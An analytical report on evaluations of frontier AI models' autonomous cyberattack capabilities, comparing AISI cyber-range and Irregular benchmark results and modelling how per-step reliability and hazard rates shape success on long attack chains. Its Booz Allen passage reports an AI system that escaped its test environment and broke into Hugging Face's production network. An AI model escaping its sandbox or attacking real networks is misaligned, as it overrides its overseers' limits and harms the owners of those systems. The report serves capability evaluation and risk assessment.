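AISI also tested closed models on both narrow tasks and whole chains. On expert-level narrow tasks, Digital Watch gives average pass rates of 52.4% for GPT-5.4, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. (AISI's own April post gives Mythos Preview 73%, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5, so the two are best treated as level.) On The Last Ones, a whole chain, GPT-5.4 finished none of its ten runs, while the other two models each finished two or three. The first models to finish the attack thus scored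 16 to 21 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4 on hard single tasks.

The six longest narrow tasks in AISI's suite would each take a human expert at least eight hours. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, and that GPT-5.5 completed five of them in every attempt. But on The Last Ones, a range that would take an expert about 20 hours, even the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed in 4 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 failed in at least 7. The models had 40 times as many tokens for the range as for a narrow task, so a tighter budget cannot explain the lower score. However, six tasks are a small sample, and the range may contain single steps that are harder than anything in them.

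Irregular produced the clearest pair of scores in September 2026, when it compared GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on single-skill challenges and on CyScenarioBench's multi-stage scenarios.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single skill: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Single skill: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Single skill: evasion | 51% | 52% |
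| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage scenarios) | 27% | 59% |

The success rate rose by 6 percentage points on network attack challenges and by 15 on exploitation challenges, while success on whole scenarios more than doubled. Compounding predicts a difference in this direction. By the square-root rule, halving the failure rate at every step would raise a model's success from 27% to 52%. Going from 27% to 59% requires cutting the failure rate by about 60%.

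The figures do not prove that compounding caused the rise, because the single-skill challenges are not the steps of the scenarios. Irregular built the two sets separately, so multiplying challenge scores does not reliably give scenario scores. Eight exploitation steps at 85% each would give GPT-5.6 Sol a 27% chance of finishing, which matches its scenario score. But GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on exploitation, so the same calculation would give it a 100% chance of finishing, and its scenario score was only 59%.

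Adding one evasion step, in which the agent must avoid detection, brings the predicted success rates closer to the actual results. A chain of four exploitation steps and one evasion step would give Sol 27% and Astra 52%, as would a chain of ten network steps and one evasion step. Because the type and number of steps can be chosen so freely and there are only two results to match, a good fit is weak evidence for any particular combination.

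GPT-6 Astra's failures on CyScenarioBench must come from something that the network and exploitation challenges do not measure. One candidate is evasion. Astra never solved two of the 22 single-skill challenges, and both must have been evasion challenges because it scored 100% in the other two categories. Another is planning and recovering from mistakes, which Irregular designed the scenarios to test. The scenarios may also contain harder versions of the same skills.

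The 59% average also doesn't show how the failures were spread across scenarios. Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10. If it finished each of those nine about two-thirds of the time, that would fit small risks building up over long chains. If it finished five of them every time and the other four in fewer than a quarter of its attempts, particular obstacles would have mattered more than length. Irregular does not report scores for each scenario or how many attempts the model had.

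The large rise on the scenarios could also have an explanation that does not involve chains. A model that already scores 94% can gain at most 6 points, so a harder test leaves room for a larger rise. On Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, which sets objectives on real software and hardware, Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges and Astra solved 86. On the challenges that Irregular had rated easy, success rose from 14% to 63%, a larger rise than on the scenarios. Some of those challenges no doubt involve several steps, but the suite is not designed to test long attacks. Compounding would therefore lead us to expect a large rise on the scenarios, but we would also expect one from a better model on any test with room to improve.

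To separate these explanations, an evaluator could start fresh runs at each step of a scenario, multiply the success rates for the steps, and compare the product with the share of runs that complete the whole scenario. If the product were higher, the difference would measure how much the success rate drops when the model has to carry out the whole attack in one run.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest range to date. It took five months to design, build and secure. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design.

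AISI deliberately built a route to the objective into The Last Ones, but not into Zero Energy, its newer network. It also gave Zero Energy many of the protections that security specialists recommend. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on individual machines. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. An agent starts on a machine with network access but no login credentials, and has to gain administrative control of the research part. AISI gave the agents only this objective and no internet access.

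AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, although AISI thought the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

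| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, less than AISI allows for one run on The Last Ones. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Many headlines gave this run's time, rounded to five hours. Some coverage compared it with the five months that AISI's staff had spent building the range. Thesis9 rightly objects that the time needed to build a test doesn't show how long a human attacker would take to solve it.

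Both Astra models finished every run, so completion rate no longer distinguishes them, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed well under half the time and money that its predecessor did.

The perfect scores cannot be converted into a per-step reliability because the network had no planted route, and so no single intended chain. Successful runs may have taken paths of different lengths. An agent that met an obstacle could also try another route, so one failure did not have to end the attempt. On a strict chain of 32 steps, a model would need to be at least 99.8% reliable per step to have an even chance of finishing 12 runs out of 12. A much less reliable model could have the same chance on a network with several routes.

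### How much a setup error helped

A misconfigured router gave the models a head start that AISI did not intend. They could reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine, without first taking over machines on the outer edge of the network. They still had no credentials, but AISI concluded that they had begun from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

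AISI had meant to measure the product of two probabilities: the chance of getting inside the network and the chance of taking over the research systems from there. The error removed most of the first part. If an Astra model could get inside only half the time, its success rate on the range as designed could be no higher than about 50%, however reliable it was afterwards. AISI plans to test the two parts separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and one inside. The Last Ones also leaves out the initial break-in.

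Several other features of AISI's test favoured the models. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. It also turned off a built-in Windows protection for credentials because it did not work well inside simulated machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched the network or responded. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, so an attacker had less to search but also fewer ways in.

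AISI gave the agents no human guidance, and it expects better scaffolds or larger budgets to improve these results. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI says its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for the models' general ability, but it is less convincing for Zero Energy itself, since a correctly configured version with every protection running would be harder than the one the models solved.

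### From no runs to every run

Irregular and AISI both found that GPT-6 Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, but by very different margins. On Irregular's scenarios, Astra's success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. On AISI's Zero Energy test, Astra succeeded in all 11 of its attempts, while Sol never succeeded.

A general reduction in errors does not easily explain both results. The rise on the scenarios corresponds to cutting the failure rate at every step by about 60%. If GPT-6 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is 90%, and Sol differed only in having the higher failure rate at every step, Sol should have succeeded in about 77% of its attempts. If Astra's true rate is only 80%, Sol should still have succeeded in more than half. These figures are rough because an average over ten branching scenarios does not follow the rule exactly, but they are far above zero.

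More likely, Zero Energy required something Sol could not do, at least within the limits AISI set. AISI's observations of the runs support this. Both Astra models did what the institute calls "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them with experiments, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, which a model could complete by recognising planted weaknesses and applying known methods. A model that cannot do such research may be unable to complete an attack on a network without a planted route, however few mistakes it makes.

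Sol could also have failed because it ran out of time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, and a slower or less efficient model might have reached its limit while following a path that would eventually have worked. Running Sol again with much larger limits would show whether it lacked an ability or just needed more time.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two such models solved it the first time AISI used the range. If earlier models were held back by a single missing ability, that would explain the error, because steady progress on the older ranges would not have shown when a model would acquire it.

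### From test networks to real ones

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber risk and rated both Astra models "Critical", the next level up, which covers novel attacks on hardened targets. AISI says its results support the Critical rating.

Irregular and AISI use "hardened" differently, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their findings. Irregular's September report found that GPT-6 Astra's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". It was referring to real, current products, and neither of the models Irregular tested solved any of the challenges in FrontierCyber's top category. AISI used the word for a simulated company network that followed good practice but had some protections switched off. An attacker may be able to take over a company by exploiting how its systems fit together, even if they can't defeat the best-protected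 products on the market.

Evidence from real networks is harder to turn into success rates. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) claims that a leading model "can now independently execute the full cyber kill chain against a real network", meaning every stage of an attack from the first scan to control of the target. The claim deserves some caution because Booz Allen is a consultancy and government contractor, and its report urges the United States to invest in this field. The report also cites a July 2026 incident in which an AI system escaped its test environment and broke into a production network belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident is strong evidence that an AI system can complete an attack outside a simulation, but it does not show how often one would, because nobody has a count of the comparable attempts that failed.

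The NCSC has gone furthest in applying the range results to real organisations. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could by themselves compromise some share of UK company networks, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds there. But he warned against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Help Net Security reports that he also expects open-weight models to reach a level comparable to Astra's during 2027, based on AISI's estimates of how far such models lag. AISI had cautioned in July that the gap it measured might not hold for the most recent jumps in capability. The gap was also wider on The Last Ones than on narrow tasks.

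## Are the steps of a real attack chain equally hard and independent?

The formula pⁿ assumes that every step is equally hard and that failures at different steps are independent. AISI's scores on The Last Ones allow a rough test of these assumptions because they include both how many runs a model finishes and the average number of steps it completes. If the formula is right, one value of p should account for both scores.

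### Fitting the formula to The Last Ones

Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 runs. A 30% chance of completing 32 equally hard steps implies a per-step reliability of about 96.3%, the 32nd root of 0.30. If a run ends at the first step it fails, it completes step 1 with probability p, step 2 with probability p², and so on. The sum of these probabilities over all 32 steps is the average number of steps completed. At 96.3% reliability, that average is about 18, but AISI reported 22.

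Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. If the steps were equally hard and independent, that would imply a per-step reliability of about 95.3% and a 22% chance of finishing, but the model finished none of its ten runs.

| Model | Score used to set p | Implied p | Prediction if all steps are equal | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs finished | 96.3% | average of 18 steps | 22 |
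| Mythos Preview | average of 22 steps | 97.6% | 46% of runs finished | 3 of 10 |
| Opus 4.6 | average of 16 steps | 95.3% | 22% of runs finished | 0 of 10 |

The values of p and the predictions are calculated from AISI's scores and are not AISI's own estimates. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes results in which the newer Mythos checkpoint finished 6 of 10 runs. The same calculation gives a p of about 98.4% for that checkpoint, which would predict an average of about 25 steps per run if all steps were equally hard.

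Ten runs are too few to reject the formula. A model with a 22% chance of finishing each run would finish none of the ten about 8% of the time, and one with a 46% chance would finish three or fewer about a quarter of the time.

But both models got further along the chain than you would expect from how many runs they finished. The seven runs that Mythos Preview did not finish averaged about 18 steps. If every step had the same p of 96.3%, unfinished runs would average only about 12 steps, because many would fail early. Seven such runs would average 18 or more only about 6% of the time. The later steps of The Last Ones therefore seem harder than the early ones, or at least harder for an agent that has already completed many steps.

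### One weak step can hold down a whole chain

A bottleneck step in the second half of the chain would produce this pattern. If an agent completes each of the other 31 steps with 99% reliability but the bottleneck with 10%, its chance of finishing all 32 is 0.99³¹ × 0.10, or about 7%.

| Reliability of the 31 ordinary steps | Reliability of the weak step | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 7% |
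| 99.9% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 50% | 37% |

Cutting the failure rate on the 31 ordinary steps to a tenth adds less than three percentage points to P, because an agent cannot finish more often than it gets past its weakest step. Improving the weak step alone adds nearly thirty. P is the product of the steps' reliabilities, so increasing any one of them by a given proportion raises P by the same proportion. Adding one percentage point to the weak step's reliability therefore raises P by a tenth, while adding it to an ordinary step's raises P by only about a hundredth.

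No step in the chain has a reliability close to 92%, which is what an evaluator would calculate from this agent's 7% completion rate alone by assuming that all steps are equally hard.

The position of the weak step does not affect P, but it greatly affects the average number of steps completed. The agent completes about 3 steps per run if the weak step comes first and about 27 if it comes last. If the weak step is the 17th, the average is 16, the same as Opus 4.6's, and the chance of finishing none of ten runs is 47% instead of 8%. Raising that step's reliability to 50% lifts the average to 21 and the share of finished runs to 37%, close to Mythos Preview's 22 steps and 3 runs in ten.

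So a single step could account for most of the difference between the two models. The close match is weak evidence that it did, because the calculation uses four adjustable numbers to match four scores. Several moderately hard steps late in the chain would also fit the scores.

### Where models get stuck

Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, gives more direct evidence that steps are unequal. If its steps were as hard as those of The Last Ones, a model with 96.3% reliability per step would finish all seven steps 77% of the time. Mythos Preview finished no runs, because it got stuck among the range's office computers.

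By the same reasoning, the newer checkpoint should have finished 89% of its Cooling Tower runs. It finished 3 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. That corresponds to about 84% reliability per step, compared with 98.4% on The Last Ones. Part of the difference may come from how AISI divided each attack, since a step on Cooling Tower may contain more work.

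A bottleneck also keeps a test from measuring reliability on the steps after it. Mythos Preview would have scored the same whether its reliability on the industrial steps was 5% or 95%.

GLM-5.2's stall after step 11 of The Last Ones may also be a bottleneck, but AISI's curve can't confirm this because it averages ten runs. If five runs had stalled at step 6 and five at step 16, the average would also be 11, without any obstacle at step 11. The curve also doesn't distinguish between the two causes of a stall that AISI names. A missing skill creates a bottleneck at one step, whereas trouble sustaining a long plan could stop a model at a step it would complete easily in a fresh run.

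### Stalls, fatal errors and the budget

A fatal error, unlike a stall, makes the objective unreachable. For example, an agent might crash the only machine that leads to the next part of the network, or delete a file it needs later.

The product rule counts both a fatal error and a stall as a failed step, although more time might end a stall but cannot undo a fatal error. When runs end because the budget runs out, the reliability of a step is the chance that the agent completes it with the tokens it has left, so a value of p means little without the budget. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as its budget approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and expected further gains beyond that. At least some of its unfinished runs may therefore have needed only more tokens. The Decoder notes that the curves of older models such as GPT-4o flatten out early, which suggests that extra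 tokens would have helped them much less.

A shared token budget also makes otherwise independent steps depend on each other. Suppose a chain has three steps, each of which takes the agent either 20 million or 50 million tokens, with equal chances, and the agent never makes an error. If each step is tested separately with a budget of 100 million tokens, the agent always succeeds. If the whole chain shares that budget, the agent finishes only when at most one step is slow, which happens half the time. The first two steps never take more than 100 million tokens together, so the agent can only run out during the third. An evaluator would record success rates of 100%, 100% and 50%, and might call the third step a bottleneck, although all three are equally hard.

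The token budget could partly explain the late failures on The Last Ones. To check, an evaluator could record how many tokens each run had left when it reached each step. If runs usually completed a step when they had many tokens left but usually failed it when they had few, the budget would be the more likely explanation.

### Failures that come in groups

Even with unlimited tokens, steps can affect one another. An agent might wrongly conclude that a certain account controls a database, complete four more steps that do not depend on that conclusion, and fail at the fifth, which does. The evaluators would record the failure at the fifth step, but the agent might pass that step every time if they tested it separately and supplied the correct information. Multiplying the scores from such separate tests would therefore overstate the agent's chance of finishing.

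Researchers use the term "compositionality gap" for the difference between the success rate on a combined task and the product of the success rates on its separate parts. *LEAD*'s review of earlier work lists examples from mathematics, puzzles and questions that require two facts.

Failures can also be linked in a way that raises the chance of finishing. Some runs may be good throughout and others bad throughout, as with the agent that worked out a network's layout correctly in only half of its runs. Suppose an agent has 99.5% reliability at every step in half of its runs, and 93% in the other half. Its average reliability at the first step is 96.25%. If it had that reliability at each of 32 independent steps, it would finish 29% of its runs. Instead, it finishes 85% of its good runs and 10% of its bad ones, or 47% overall. The bad runs tend to end early, so the failure rate among the surviving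 runs falls along the chain.

This kind of link does not explain the mismatch on The Last Ones. The agent in the example completes about 21 steps on average, and a chain of equal steps with that average would finish only 40% of runs. Mixing good and bad runs makes an agent finish more runs than a chain of equal steps with the same average would, but the two Claude models finished fewer. Some runs were no doubt better than others, but something else must have outweighed the effect, possibly a hard late step, a shrinking budget, or a failure rate that rises during a run.

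### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. This may have been because a longer record is harder for a model to use, whatever it contains, or because the model's earlier mistakes, which remained in the record, made new ones more likely.

To separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of a long record, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format. They chose what share of these answers would be wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. If none were wrong, any remaining loss of accuracy had to come from the record's length.

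Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the record had no errors, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they too lost accuracy when it contained errors.

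The researchers suggest that the cause is how language models learn. Much of their training consists of predicting the most likely next piece of text, and after a record full of errors, the most likely next piece may be another error.

With thinking switched on, however, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. These models are trained partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing the task instead of continuing a text plausibly. The record of earlier turns also leaves out the model's reasoning, so the model may approach each turn afresh. The reasoning the researchers inspected did not refer to earlier answers.

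For models without thinking, deleting the earlier history helped. Asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, and neither did prompting them to write out intermediate steps.

Many current models reason before they act, so self-conditioning in this narrow sense may have only a small effect on their attacks on cyber ranges. However, Sinha and colleagues report it for agents in more realistic tests, including simulated household tasks and online shopping.

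A wrong belief could still lead a model to the wrong result, even if the model is immune to self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues scored a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even if its starting total was wrong. After one mistake, a thinking model could therefore get every later turn right and still report the wrong final sum. Likewise, an agent with a false picture of a network can reason well at every later step and still not reach the database.

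### A step that fails every time

A model can also fail at the same step in almost every run. *LEAD* isolated this problem with two puzzles and supplied the winning strategy for each. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two blocks of n coloured pieces along a row by sliding and jumping them, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.

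In the main comparison, the researchers called the model separately for each move and showed it only the current position. This ruled out self-conditioning and the effects of a long record, leaving only the difficulty of each move.

On Tower of Hanoi, the moves were nearly equally hard. With up to 12 discs, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at any move. On Checkers Jumping, most moves had error rates close to zero, but a few had error rates above 50%. This happened for o4-mini with 12 or more pieces a side and for GPT-5.2 with 15.

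They then tried majority voting, in which the model answers the same question repeatedly until one answer leads by three votes. Voting removes random errors, because wrong answers differ from one another while right answers agree. But if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer for a move, more votes only make the error more certain. The table gives GPT-5.2's results with voting and with the remedy that *LEAD* proposes.

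| Pieces a side | Moves needed | Finished with voting | Finished with LEAD's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 almost always finished a puzzle of 288 moves but never finished one of 255. No single per-move success rate p could produce both results, because pⁿ, the chance of getting n moves right, cannot rise as n increases. The outcome depended on whether a puzzle contained a move that the model consistently got wrong.

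The hard moves also differed between models, so a bottleneck depends on the model as well as the task. This could explain why GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 stayed level for 11 steps of The Last Ones and then diverged.

LEAD's remedy restores some of the model's context. When the model's answers for a move disagree, the method asks it to work out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then combines the answers. A wrong move may then lead to a contradiction, which the model can use to notice and correct the mistake. With 13 pieces a side, o4-mini never finished with voting but finished 76% of the time with this method.

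GPT-5.2 sometimes got past a hard move in the middle of a longer stretch, even though it failed when the same move came first. Once it got the first move of a stretch right, it tended to get the rest right too. An evaluator who tests each step of an attack with a fresh agent might therefore find a bottleneck that would not appear in a full run.

Unlike these models, an agent on a network can read error messages, use tools and run experiments, so it has more ways to discover that an approach is wrong. But if a step requires a method that the agent does not know and cannot work out, it will fail at that step in run after run, however reliable it is on the other steps.

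### Did the Astra models gain reliability or a new ability?

On Zero Energy, AISI's hardened company network, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and the two newer Astra models succeeded in all 23 of their completed runs. Either the Astra models make fewer mistakes in general, or they can do something that Sol could not.

Fitting pⁿ cannot show whether the steps are equally hard and independent, because AISI planted no attack route in the range and the number of steps is not fixed. Choosing a short route is also part of the skill, so GPT-6.2 Astra's faster times may reflect fewer steps, quicker steps or both.

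The case for general reliability is stronger if the agent can take several routes. On a strict chain, the 60% cut in the failure rate that would explain GPT-6 Astra's gain on Irregular's scenarios is too small to explain Sol's failures. But suppose the network offers ten equally difficult routes, the agent has time to try them all, and failures on different routes are independent. For the newer model to succeed in 90% of its runs, each route needs to work only about 21% of the time. Before the cut, each route would have worked about 2% of the time, and the older model would have succeeded in only about 18% of its runs. At that rate, it would fail ten runs in a row about one time in seven.

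These assumptions are generous, because trying ten routes takes many tokens and the routes would probably not be independent. If they all passed through one well-protected service or required the same kind of original work, a model that could not overcome that obstacle would fail on every route.

AISI saw both Astra models do original research, which is evidence for a new ability. According to Help Net Security, this research drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography. Engadget quotes AISI as concluding that the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it had reported.

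AISI had not seen such research on its earlier ranges, but this does not show that older models were incapable of it. An agent that can finish an attack with a known method has little reason to do original research.

Irregular's tests on real software and hardware also suggest that the gains were uneven. Irregular reports that success rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. If each rate described a single chain of steps, these rises would correspond to cutting the failure rate per step by about 77%, 37% and 47%. A general improvement should produce more similar cuts, while new skills would help a lot with some challenges and hardly at all with others. But the rates are averages over many different challenges. Sol also did about equally well at all three levels, so Irregular's labels may not match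 what models find difficult.

The two explanations also overlap. Original research consists of many smaller steps, such as choosing a hypothesis, designing a test, reading the result correctly and fixing a faulty tool. If the research took 20 such steps, an agent with 85% reliability at each would complete it 4% of the time, and one with 97% would complete it 54% of the time. A steady rise in reliability would therefore look like a new ability to an evaluator who counted the research as a single step instead of recording each smaller one.

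A missing ability still seems the more likely reason for Sol's failures, because the alternative depends on many independent routes and enough budget to try them. But having the ability doesn't fully explain the Astra models' success. Even with a 90% chance of success per run, 23 successes in a row would happen only about 9% of the time. The models must also have been able to use the ability reliably, or to recover when it failed.

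Sol's logs from Zero Energy would help decide between the explanations. If Sol formed similar hypotheses but made mistakes testing them, the difference was mainly reliability. If it kept trying known methods until its budget ran out, it probably lacked the ability to do the research at all.

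## How does success fall as cyber tasks get longer?

Steps can measure a task's length only if the test's builders have listed them, and two builders may list the same attack differently. Time can measure any task. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled human needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. The model's own speed does not matter, because human time is used only to estimate how much work a task involves.

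### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a very simple rule in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). For every minute of work that a task would take a human, the agent runs the same risk of failing. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies lifetimes, calls this risk the hazard rate: the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given success so far. If the hazard rate is constant and T is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

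S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

An agent with a one-hour horizon completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. The horizon T is therefore a half-life. An agent that has completed the first hour of a long task still has a 50% chance of completing the next hour.

Ord fitted this curve to METR's results on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. His curve has one adjustable number for each model, while METR's has two. He judged that his fitted about as well overall, though he made no formal statistical comparison. Only some of the tasks involved cybersecurity, and he left open whether the rule would hold for other sets of tasks.

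Many hidden subtasks would produce such a curve. A programming task may contain dozens of unmarked points at which a mistake ruins the result, and a task twice as long has about twice as many. If the agent must get past all of them, and the risks are equal and independent, the chance of success falls exponentially with length. This is pⁿ with n measured in minutes instead of steps. The calculation doesn't require dividing the task into steps, because a 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks in a row.

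Ord noticed that humans did not follow the constant-hazard rule. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and over 20% of those that took 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would give a success rate of 0.4%. (Ord's essay mistakenly gives 6.25%, which understates the gap.) People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the figures may simply combine people of different ability.

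### Two horizons that do not match

If the hazard is constant, a model's 50% horizon should be ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or about 3.1, times as long as its 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these horizons at 59 minutes and 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise in the data.

Claude Opus 4.5 was much further from the constant-hazard prediction. On METR's original suite in late 2025, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of about 11. A constant hazard with the same 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes and a 94% success rate on 27-minute tasks.

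Ord soon had another reason to doubt his rule. In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for lifetimes whose risk changes with age:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ sets how long tasks can get before success drops, and the shape κ sets how the hazard changes as a task goes on. At κ = 1 the hazard is constant and the formula becomes Ord's. The hazard rises if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1, as it does for a product whose defects mostly show up early. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9. For humans it was about 0.37. More capable models had a better λ, but κ showed no clear link with model size.

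Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because the curve's second parameter came out below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a two-parameter curve always fits at least as well as a one-parameter version of itself. The table, calculated from the formula, shows what the change means for agents with the same 50% horizon.

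| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Agents do better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon than Ord first predicted, and worse on shorter ones. The shortfall on shorter tasks matters most when someone needs high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to about 4 minutes if its hazard were constant, but only up to about 16 seconds if κ were 0.6.

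Such figures depend heavily on which curve is fitted. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's own, and each fitted better for seven of the models. The two curves are nearly the same in the middle, where most of the data lie, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's. A κ of 0.6 also does not fit Opus 4.5, because it implies a ratio of 6.6 between the two horizons instead of 11. Ord had expected the model's κ to be closer to the human value, but Hamilton's estimate was about the same as for other models. Ord found this puzzling and tentatively attributed it to noise.

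### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

The hazard can also appear to fall when it is constant within every task, if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that at every length, 60% of tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 18 hours, and 40% are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Averaged over all tasks, the agent completes 68% at one hour, 58% at two hours, 54% at three and 52% at four. The risk of failure therefore appears to fall from 32% in the first hour to 14% in the second, 7% in the third and 5% in the fourth. This happens because the agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so its successes at greater lengths come almost entirely from the easy ones.

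This agent's 50% horizon is 4 hours 46 minutes and its 80% horizon is 28 minutes, almost exactly METR's figures for Opus 4.5. The agreement is not evidence that METR's tasks divide this way, because three numbers could be adjusted to match only two. But it does show that a ratio of 11 is compatible with a constant hazard in every task.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 essay. It weakens the reason he later gave for changing his mind, because all the models faced largely the same tasks, and one mixture of easy and hard tasks could push κ below 1 for all of them.

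*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that, within a standard statistical model, a fitted κ below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays level or rises within each task, as long as difficulty varies enough between tasks. No amount of data on the horizon curve alone would show which of these is happening.

Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard is constant within a task. If it is, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of an equally difficult two-hour task succeeds, because the total risk is the same. This remains true after averaging over easy and hard tasks, and in the example above both figures are 58%. The long run would succeed more often than the pair if the hazard fell during a task, and less often if it rose.

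When Zhao applied this comparison to METR's published runs, no model showed a clearly falling hazard in any of the main analyses. All five leading models in the older of two data releases appeared to have a rising hazard. Results from the newer release were less clear. Of the five leading models that allowed the strictest version of the comparison, three showed a rise, but no leading model did when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

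The method assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which nobody has verified. Long tasks may also be harder per minute than short ones, which would look the same as a hazard that rises as the agent works. The paper is a recent preprint by a single author, who reports relying heavily on AI assistants for the derivations and code. Even so, the algebra behind the comparison is simple, and it leaves Ord's correction without firm support as a claim about what happens during a task, although the correction still holds as a description of how success falls across METR's set of tasks.

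Zhao argues that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths to measure the hazard within it. Cyber ranges come close, because evaluators record how far each run gets along one fixed attack. On The Last Ones, the two Claude models' scores suggested that the later steps were harder, which would mean a rising hazard. However, the samples were small, and a shrinking token budget could have had the same effect.

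### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI estimates horizons for cyber tasks alone, using its suite of narrow tasks. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, based on timed attempts for over a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

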